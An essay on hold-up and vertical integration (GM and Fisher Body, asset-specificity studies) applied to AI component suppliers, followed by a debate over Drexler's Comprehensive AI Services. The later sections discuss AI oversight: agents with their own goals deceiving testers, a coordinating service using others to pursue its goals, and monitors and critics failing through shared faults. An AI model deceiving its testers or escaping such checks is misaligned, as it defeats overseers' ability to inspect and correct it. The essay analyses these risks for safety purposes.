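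To put the fourth step in numbers, suppose a supplier earns a premium of p a year from a customer, above what it could earn elsewhere, and expects the relationship to continue indefinitely. At an interest rate r, the stream of premiums is worth p/r today. The supplier has no reason to cheat as long as p/r is greater than G, its one-time gain from cheating. With a premium of 1 a year and an interest rate of 10%, p/r is 10. This would deter a hold-up worth 8 but not one worth 80, the two quasi-rents in the earlier encoder example. To prevent the larger hold-up, the customer would have to pay a premium of more than 8 a year. A cheap adapter therefore makes ordinary contracts more reliable, even if it only reduces the quasi-rent. Reputation gives less protection when both sides know when the relationship will end, since a supplier in its last year has no future business to lose.

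The fifth step is the least secure. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, point out that transaction-cost theories usually assume that hold-up is milder inside a firm but often don't explain why. Hold-up can occur inside a firm too, because employees with specialised training can make demands on their employer.

A rival theory, the property-rights theory of the firm, holds that a merger can make matters worse by weakening one side's incentive to invest. In the simple version that Lafontaine and Slade present, each party invests halfway between what it would invest if it received the full return and what would be worth investing if the deal collapsed and it had to take its next best option. Suppose an encoder's maker would invest 10, the best level, if it received the full return. If the maker owns the encoder, its next best option would justify investing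 6, so it invests 8. If the customer owns the encoder, the maker's next best option would justify only 2, so it invests 6. Buying the encoder makes the customer safer, but the encoder is worse. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on whose investment contributes more.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

Klein and colleagues' main example is General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body. In 1919 the two companies signed a ten-year contract in which GM promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. This protected Fisher if it invested in equipment for GM's cars. To protect GM, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, limited it to what Fisher charged other customers for similar bodies, and provided for arbitration.

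Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. According to the 1978 article, GM came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants beside GM's assembly plants. GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924 and bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Klein later argued that the cost-plus price had encouraged Fisher to use too much labour and ship bodies long distances, because Fisher earned 17.6% on every extra dollar of cost.

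Ronald Coase, whose 1937 essay on why firms exist founded this branch of economics, disputed nearly all of this. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) emphasised that GM had already bought 60% of Fisher Body's shares in 1919, though an agreement limited its control for five years. Fred Fisher, the eldest of the brothers who ran Fisher Body, joined GM's executive committee in 1922, and his brother Lawrence became head of Cadillac in 1925. Coase thought it absurd that the brothers would have cheated a company they were helping to run.

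Coase also found that the car body plants Fisher built from 1922 to 1925 were near GM plants, in places such as Flint, Pontiac and St. Louis. He thought the testimony Klein relied on was about who should pay for the plants. GM paid for at least one of them, and Fred Fisher suggested building some on GM's land and leasing them to his company.

In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein (2009) conceded that the new plants of 1922–24 were beside GM's, but argued that a supplier can threaten one thing to obtain another, so building the plants did not rule out a hold-up. In *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, he concentrated on a later dispute, in which GM wanted a new body plant in Flint and the Fisher brothers preferred to expand their plant in Detroit. Klein regards this as a hold-up that broke a contract which had worked for more than five years. Coase suggests the more ordinary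 reason that Fisher had other customers and could supply them more cheaply from Detroit. Similarly, a component maker might prefer to improve its general model while its largest customer wants a version fitted to its own system, without either behaving badly.

Using company records, the sociologist Robert Freeland (2000) found that GM first invested to gain the brothers' specialised skills, and bought the rest of Fisher Body mainly because it feared they would leave and had trouble financing new plants. He argues that the brothers did hold up GM, but only after they had become its employees. If he is right, the merger did not prevent hold-up, as the theory expects mergers to do. An AI company that buys a supplier to secure a component may face the same problem if only a few engineers know how to retrain the component.

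### Tests on many firms

One disputed merger can't show whether the theory holds generally. Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, tested it on data from the American car industry using a probit model, which estimates how each feature of a part changes the probability that the car maker produces it in-house. Car makers were more likely to produce a part in-house if it took more engineering effort to design or if only one company used it. According to the conclusion quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), GM and Ford were wary of letting a supplier do the development work before production, because the supplier would learn things that gave it an advantage over later bidders.

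A supplier's knowledge of a customer's system, like co-adaptation, builds up while the two sides work together. A supplier that had adapted an encoder to that system would know which training settings failed and which inputs caused trouble, and a new supplier would have to discover this for itself.

Companies that depend heavily on each other can sign long contracts instead of merging. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the two sides committed to longer terms at signing when relationship-specific investments mattered more.

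Lafontaine and Slade surveyed studies of this kind. The table counts the results they list for five types of specificity. A significant result is one that would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real effect.

| Type of specificity | Results listed | More integration | Of these, significant | Less integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Skills and knowledge | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
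| Capacity for one customer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Timing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The evidence is most consistent for skills and knowledge. The one exception, a significant result from the shoe trade, concerns makers that own shops, not makers that own suppliers. Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of the evidence overwhelming.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. Two studies by the same three researchers supply six of the 22 results. Many measures of specificity come from interviews and questionnaires. Most studies compare firms at a single time, which makes cause hard to establish, since a firm may choose more specialised equipment because it already owns its supplier. The theory predicts trouble only when specificity and gaps in the contract occur together, but few studies tested the combination.

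Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed causation by studying coal contracts before and after a 1990 change in American clean-air law. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how contracts changed for utilities the law affected with how they changed for other utilities. The results supported the theory's prediction about how contracts change when specificity falls.

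A study of British manufacturing in the survey found more integration where the buyer did a lot of research but less where the supplier did. Lafontaine and Slade think this supports the property-rights theory, since a supplier whose own research matters most should keep control of its assets. In AI, both sides often do a lot of research, so it is unclear from the theory whether they would integrate. The industries in the table also mostly make, sell or transport physical goods, which a supplier can't copy the way it can copy a trained component.

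### Where a design can be divided

In transaction cost economics, an asset is specific to the extent that it loses value when it leaves its partner. In a 2000 article, the management scholar Melissa Schilling instead considered how much a system gains when its parts fit one another, which she called synergistic specificity. A product has high synergistic specificity if its parts work much better together when each is designed for the others than when each follows a common standard. Schilling argued that such products resist division into interchangeable parts, but that customers with varied needs create pressure to divide them because they want to mix parts to suit themselves.

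For neural networks, the gain from joint training measures synergistic specificity. This gain can be large even if the component would also work well with other partners, as may be true of encoders trained for robots. In that case, two companies can have good reason to train their components together but much less reason to merge.

In a sale, the two sides must define what passes between them, count it and agree on payment. Carliss Baldwin, who studies how product design shapes industries, argued in 2008 that this costs little at "thin crossing points" in a production process, where only a few simple things pass from one group of tasks to another. Within a closely connected group of tasks, people constantly exchange information and half-finished work, and pricing every exchange would be impractical.

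Companies sell text by the million tokens because a token is easy to define and count. The signals that two halves of a network exchange in joint training are also easy to count, but they are hard to price because each update to one half changes which signals the other half can use. Baldwin's reasoning is therefore another argument for putting one organisation in charge of the training run, but not for letting it own every component.

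Engineers can also redesign the work to create a thin crossing point, where little has to pass between the parties. Shi and colleagues did this by having data owners hand over only finished experts and their router entries.

Novak and Eppinger argue from evidence on the car industry that complex product designs and in-house production are each more worthwhile when a firm also has the other. But a divisible design does not always lead to separate firms. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, consider AI agents that divide a request among tools from different suppliers. Such agents make it cheap to combine outside tools, but someone still has to check the result and take responsibility for it. They expect a firm to keep part of the work under its own control if checking that part is expensive, or if the firm can't legally or practically pass responsibility for it to another.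 For example, a company might sell the extraction of data from documents as a separate service but keep the signing of an audit for itself.

*Redrawing the AI Map* is purely theoretical, but it shows that firms may have reasons unrelated to co-adaptation for keeping AI work in-house. Mergers in the AI industry are therefore weak evidence that co-adaptation leads to common ownership. For example, SpaceX bought Cursor after the two had spent months training a model together, but it also gained a popular product through which to sell its models.

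### What copying changes

When a factory owner converts a machine for one customer, the machine can no longer be used for its old purpose. The owner of a trained component can copy the weights, adapt the copy to one partner and keep the general-purpose original. The owner then has less to lose when the partner demands better terms.

Suppose a supplier owns a machine worth 60 in general use. A robot maker asks the supplier to adapt it. The adaptation costs 6, and the robot maker spends another 4 changing its own product to match. Once adapted, the machine would be worth only 10 to anyone else. A second case is the same except that the asset is an image encoder, and the supplier adapts a copy that nobody else can use.

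| | Machine | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Value in general use | 60 | 60 |
| Supplier's cost of adapting it | 6 | 6 |
| General value left after adaptation | 10 | 60 |
| Most the supplier could lose | 56 | 6 |
| Robot maker's cost of matching | 4 | 4 |

The machine's supplier needs 66 to break even, which is the general value it gives up plus the cost of adaptation. After the work is done, the robot maker could offer just over 10, and the supplier would have no better option. The encoder's supplier needs only 6 for the adapted copy. The robot maker could still refuse to pay, but this supplier would go on selling the original to its other customers.

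The robot maker is also exposed. If it switches to an equally good encoder at the same price, it has to spend 4 on matching again. The supplier can therefore raise its price from 6 to almost 10 once the matching work is complete. Copying the encoder doesn't help the robot maker, because the matching work is in its own product. Together, the two firms have at most 10 at stake, compared with 60 for the machine, and an ordinary contract might well protect the smaller amount.

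Copying also affects the property-rights argument, because the encoder's maker has a good fallback if it keeps an original that many customers want. If the best level of investment is 10 and the fallback would justify 9, the maker invests 9.5. This applies to work on the original, but the maker has little more reason than the machine's owner to pay for improvements that help only one partner.

This advantage has several limits. A component that engineers trained jointly with its partners from the beginning may have no general original to keep. The supplier may also have to repeat the adaptation whenever it improves the original, and so pay 6 for each version instead of 6 once. If the customer insists that the supplier sell nothing to the customer's competitors, the original is worth little during the contract. The engineers' time and the computers that the supplier set aside for the project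 are as hard to copy as a factory.

Copying also puts the supplier at risk, because a customer that receives the weights can copy them as easily as the supplier can and may keep using them after the contract ends or pass them on. The supplier can avoid this by running the component on its own computers, but the customer then depends on the supplier for every request. Hold-up is only one of the risks the two sides have to divide, and an arrangement that protects one side may expose the other.

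### Substitutes for ownership

When Coase visited American businesses as a student in 1931–32, he suspected that specialised equipment would lead customers to take over their suppliers. The businessmen he met were unconvinced, because customers could already solve the problem more simply by buying the equipment and leaving it in the supplier's plant. Coase also visited A. O. Smith, which made car frames hundreds of miles from GM's Michigan plants, using equipment largely specific to GM's cars. He later found that the two companies had worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

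For a trained component, the equivalent is that the customer owns the adapted copy, or the small adapter, while the supplier keeps the original. If the adapter runs on top of the supplier's model, the customer also needs a licence to keep running that version of the model. An independent third party could hold the weights and release them if the supplier withdrew.

Long contracts are a second substitute for common ownership, as in the coal industry, but their terms need care. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, argues that a rigid long-term contract can itself create a hold-up when conditions change, and that ownership is more flexible. In Klein's account, GM's promise to buy only from Fisher was meant to protect Fisher, but it gave Fisher power over GM. A contract that paid a supplier its computing costs plus a percentage for every retraining run would give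 the supplier little reason to retrain efficiently.

One party can also put something of its own at risk. Klein and colleagues describe Tastee-Freeze, an ice cream chain that required its franchisees to buy their equipment but rented them one patented part for a dollar a month. Without that part, the rest had little resale value. A franchisee who let quality fall could lose the contract and much of the investment, so the specific equipment helped enforce the agreement. But franchisees could also lose much of their investment if the chain ended their contracts unfairly.

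Open weights protect a customer only for the version it has already downloaded, because it can't force the developer to release an improved one. But the customer can take those weights to another supplier, as it can with published interfaces.

A 1997 fire in Japan that shut down the plant of Aisin, Toyota's main supplier of a brake valve, shows how valuable this can be. *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies* (Harada, 2026) describes how more than 60 firms, some with no previous ties to Toyota, quickly converted their production lines to make the part from Aisin's blueprints, with no guarantee of payment. The plant was hard to replace, but the blueprints allowed other firms with skilled staff and suitable machines to do the same work. A customer with open weights similarly needs a company with the computers and experience to use them.

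### Specificity can change over time

Harada uses a mathematical model to argue that the choice between a contract and a merger can affect whether an asset stays specific. In the model, a firm builds up a stock of specific capital. If the stock passes a threshold, the knowledge behind the capital becomes useful to other customers, although the equipment may still fit only one customer.

Before the threshold, the best level of specific capital is

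K* = (βA − m) / (2βb)

Here A is the return on the first unit of capital, b sets how fast returns diminish, m is the cost of maintaining each unit, and β is the share of the returns that the firm keeps. A merged firm keeps all of them, so β = 1, while a firm that sells to a separate partner keeps less. With A = 10, b = 1 and m = 2, the merged firm builds 4 units of capital, and a separate firm that keeps half of the returns builds 3. If the threshold is 3.5, only the merged firm reaches it. Harada concludes that when nobody foresees wider uses, integration makes them more likely to emerge because it encourages investment.

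The result can reverse if firms foresee the wider uses and expect them to be valuable enough. Staying separate may then be better, and merging too early could sacrifice some of the benefit. Harada calls this the asset specificity dilemma. The reversal depends partly on the assumption that a separate firm bears only its share of the diminishing returns from its original customer but keeps all the income from new uses. If it had to share that income, the case for staying separate would be weaker. The model is also not supported by data.

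In one of Harada's historical examples, American textile firms first developed machine tools for their own use, and independent toolmakers took over as the tools proved useful to other industries. Adapters for neural networks could develop in a similar way. A company might pay for a connector between two of its own models and learn methods that work for many other pairs, after which a separate supplier could sell connectors to any company. Companies that had merged because conversion was expensive would then lose their original reason for common ownership, and separating would be harder than letting a contract expire.

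## Does this count against AI organised as separate services?

Co-adaptation may influence what kind of AI developers build as well as who owns it. If parts trained together always worked better, developers might build one large general system instead of the many separate services that Eric Drexler proposed in 2019.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler argues that many AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do everything that a single self-improving agent with its own goals could do. Writers on AI safety had mostly pictured advanced AI as such an agent. In Drexler's proposal, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, services that specialise in AI development would build a new service when no existing one covered a task. General intelligence would then be a property of the whole collection, including its ability to add services.

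Drexler takes his idea of a boundary from software engineering. Engineers define a software component by its function and its interface (how other programs call it), and they leave the inner workings to its maker. They can replace one speech recogniser with another if both accept the same requests and return the same kind of answer. Services also call narrower services, and he expects the result to be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

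Drexler assumes that useful knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. His examples are organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. People learn these subjects separately, and a company that needs all four gains little by merging the daily work, although someone has to coordinate it. If AI tasks divide in the same way, training the services separately loses little, because few useful corrections would pass between them.

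Drexler accepts that neural networks are opaque, and his proposal does not assume that people can read every signal. He allows for components that have distinct functions but closely integrated representations. He even suggests that a system could choose a service by representing the request and every available service as lists of numbers and picking the closest match. The services that make requests and those that fulfil them would train together so that their lists lined up. A new supplier would have to fit its service into this learned space before it could receive requests, much as a new language model has to join Kim's shared space.

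Drexler also considered how end-to-end training would affect his proposal. If it could produce very broad systems efficiently and well, he wrote, engineers might be unable to identify and separate the functions of components, or train and test them intensively. He doubted this would happen, because a general system serves many different ends. He thought it implausible that training a single system was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

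He also thought that components would be more reliable if they learned outside any one application. Children rarely chase balls on roads but often do so in playgrounds, so a model of human behaviour that learned only from driving might not expect a child to run after a ball.

Drexler cites a translation system as evidence that tasks divide naturally. Its router sent fragments of sentences to a few experts out of thousands, and the experts came to specialise in different aspects of text without anyone assigning them subjects. This shows that a division of labour can emerge during training, but not that anyone could sell the experts separately, because they had trained jointly with the router and each other.

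### Learned interfaces

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He broadly agrees that services could replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything, and he accepts that a general AI may consist of modules. But he thinks it would be "very uncompetitive" to require people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate, because people don't understand the best cognitive structures well enough to design them, and learned representations already outperform those that people devise.

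His example is the essay itself. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that impression to a separate essay-writing service.

Ngo adds that the proposal depends on each service having a specific, known task. If any part that does useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and a collection of such services could be as dangerous as a single agent.

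Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also expected a single system to outperform services at most tasks once developers could build one, according to the excerpts in Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Two years later he refined this, suggesting that each task has a threshold of data, computation and model size above which end-to-end training does better and below which a structured system does better. The threshold is higher for harder tasks. On this view, as resources grow, end-to-end systems should take over one task after another, while structured systems handle the newest and hardest.

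The measured gains from joint training partly support Shah, since which method did better in Shi's study depended on the computing budget. Morrison's experts are a partial test of Ngo's claim, because people chose the experts' subjects in advance, and this division reduced performance only slightly outside coding. But the experts still communicated through learned representations inside one network, so the experiment did not test interfaces that people could read.

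### One base model for many services

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, raised a different problem more than four years after Drexler's proposal. He had understood the proposal to mean that developers would train a new model for each task, though he acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this. Developers instead came to rely on foundation models, which are trained on a broad range of data and then need only a little more training for each task.

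In Barnett's invented example, training a model from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a foundation model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Barnett concludes that automation could arrive much more suddenly than the services model suggests, and that only a few firms could afford to make the best foundation models. He still expects specialised services, because a general model costs more to run than, for example, a compressed one that only translates.

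This argument is about spreading one large cost over many uses, so it does not depend on co-adaptation and would apply even if engineers could swap every component freely.

Drexler had envisaged specialised systems for specialised services. Reviewing his proposal after large language models arrived, he noted that a single model can translate, summarise and write code. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, though he did not think the point decisive. He also argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can fit one model to many tasks through further training or instructions.

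In Drexler's later work, a service is often a role that a model plays. *Role Architectures* proposes building strong problem-solving systems from AI systems that play diverse roles, which language models can readily do. It divides each role into short, separate tasks and recommends fixing in advance which inputs the model receives and which actions it can take. *The Open Agency Model* adds limits on time and budget. One model might propose plans and another criticise them before people choose. Both could be copies of the same network with different instructions, so separate services need not be separate networks.

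In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI has continued to develop in this direction and that systems of many components are becoming dominant. He cites a 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that such systems increasingly produce the best results. This supports the idea that developers combine models with other models and tools, but it doesn't show that the models themselves are becoming more modular. The language models in these systems are usually large networks whose layers were trained together.

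### How large is a natural unit of work?

Hanson, an economist, treats the dispute as a question about the size of what he calls lumps, which are sets of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several could. He points out that Drexler and his critics agree that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than what happens inside each service. They disagree about how much of the work has to happen there.

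Hanson compares the fear of one dominant AI with the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalist firms would merge into a few giants. Most scholars today don't expect this, he writes, because smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a particular reason to make something in-house. Hanson thinks writers on AI make a similar mistake when they expect one vast system with little internal structure. He argues that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more.

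The comparison with firms has a weakness. Larger firms tend to have weaker incentives and more bureaucracy, which help limit their size, but joint training does not by itself bring these problems to a network. Retraining does become more expensive as a network takes on more subjects, which might keep lumps small even where joint training gives better results, but we can't infer from Hanson's analogy how small.

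He also lists causes of large technology firms that are unrelated to lumps, including patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them. If large AI firms are dangerous, he argues, governments should reduce these incentives first. Co-adaptation would not change that priority, since these incentives apply whether or not a firm's services were trained together.

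### What co-adaptation changes

According to *Reframing superintelligence*, structured AI systems come from composing components, not from dividing up a single general system. Most co-adaptation experiments instead cut up a finished network. Their results are a strong reason not to expect developers to make services by slicing up a general model, but they provide little evidence about services that developers build separately and connect through text.

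The services view is really several claims, and different facts weaken different ones.

| Fact | Claim that it weakens | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of one network come to depend on each other | Developers can assemble a network from separately supplied blocks | Firms can sell the finished network as a service |
| Joint training has a clear advantage in some fields, such as coding | Developers can divide any task finely at little cost | Separate services work well for tasks that share little |
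| One foundation model can serve many tasks | Each service has its own separately trained model | Each service has a bounded task |
| Some models work better together when they exchange internal states | Buyers can replace any service without loss | Buyers can replace a service that can also use text |
| One firm can own many separate services | Separate services mean many competing suppliers | People can inspect what passes between services |

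The fourth row matters most for Drexler's proposal, because it concerns dependence between services. Shah discussed such a case with a reader of his commentary, in which a language model would supply representations to a text classifier, a keyboard corrector and a translator, and each of these would send back corrections to improve the shared representation. Shah thought the representation would become more specialised to these services and harder for people to interpret. By the same reasoning, it would become harder to replace the original translator with an outside one.

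Drexler allows for such arrangements. In correspondence with Shah, he listed opaque numerical signals among the ways that services could communicate, and suggested jointly training systems that often work on the same tasks. He expected direct links to be sparse, since services for organic synthesis and ancient Greek would have little useful information to exchange. That is plausible for those two, but a service that writes code and another that tests it would have much more to exchange, and firms have the most reason to jointly train the services that work together most often. Co-adaptation could therefore combine some services into larger units while leaving most pairs separate.

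This leaves open whether a collection of services would behave like an agent. Ngo thinks it might, for reasons that don't involve joint training. He argues that some service would have to assign work to all the others, which would require a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning. If that service had goals of its own, it could use the others to pursue them. He also expects companies to remove people from decision-making once they can no longer improve on the system's decisions, and then perhaps to give the system an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Both dangers could arise even if every component were easy to replace.

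### Inspection and testing

Drexler argues that boundaries between services improve safety by giving people places to inspect, restrict and replace parts of a system. For example, engineers can test a vision component before using it in a new product, or have one service check another's work. Tests are harder to interpret when the component is part of an agent with its own goals, because the agent may have an incentive to deceive the testers.

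Some of these safeguards work even if nobody can read the signals. Engineers can limit what a component reveals by limiting its inputs, because it can't pass on information it never received, whatever code it uses. They can also watch which services a system calls. Drexler's example is a system that organises food production. It would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request to a service that can synthesise nerve poisons might set off a warning.

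Other safeguards depend more on the form of the signal. When one component passes information to another through a learned representation, engineers can train another network to extract a particular kind of information from it. If that network succeeds, the information is present, but if it fails, Drexler concludes only that the information is probably absent, and he excludes representations that are opaque by design. The method also detects only the kinds of information that engineers think to look for, whereas a person reading a written message may notice something unexpected.

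Shah accepts that separate services would be more transparent but doubts that they would stay separate. He argues that as developers integrate them, it becomes harder to tell what information each service lacks and to notice malicious behaviour, so the safeguards in Drexler's proposal would no longer apply.

Checking work at readable boundaries also takes time. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Peter McCluskey on a project to cure cancer in which people check that each smaller goal is compatible with human welfare. He thinks this could delay a cure by hours or perhaps months compared with an agent working alone, which might tempt someone to use the agent.

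Drexler's later work relies mainly on written plans. A service that proposes a plan has to describe it so that other services can act on it, and people can usually read that description too. *Role Architectures* recommends favouring proposals with clear explanations that survive scrutiny. But a readable plan does not necessarily reveal how the model arrived at it. One commenter argued that engineers should also examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan.

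Defenders of integrated models can reply that developers can test the whole system, whatever its internal boundaries. Drexler himself gives a good example in *Reframing superintelligence*, where makers of self-driving cars pool the experience of a whole fleet, train new software centrally and test it before release. If developers correct each error soon after it first occurs, a given car in a fleet of N has at most about a 1/N chance of being the one that encounters it.

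This works well for errors that a society can tolerate once. Testing catches the common ones before release, and the rare ones show up in the fleet afterwards. It protects much less against a failure whose first occurrence is a catastrophe. Faults found this way can also be hard to trace to one part, as in end-to-end driving systems.

Drexler acknowledges that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, so separate services also need to be tested as a whole system. Ngo adds that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

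In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that people can trust a well-organised system without trusting every component in it, because rivals, critics and monitors check each other's work. These checks are weaker if the components share the same faults. Barnett warns that problems in a foundation model might carry over to the many models that developers adapt from it. A critic and a planner adapted from the same model could then miss the same error, even if they communicated only in plain English. Drexler answers that developers can make models differ through training and instructions, but he does not measure how different their mistakes would be.
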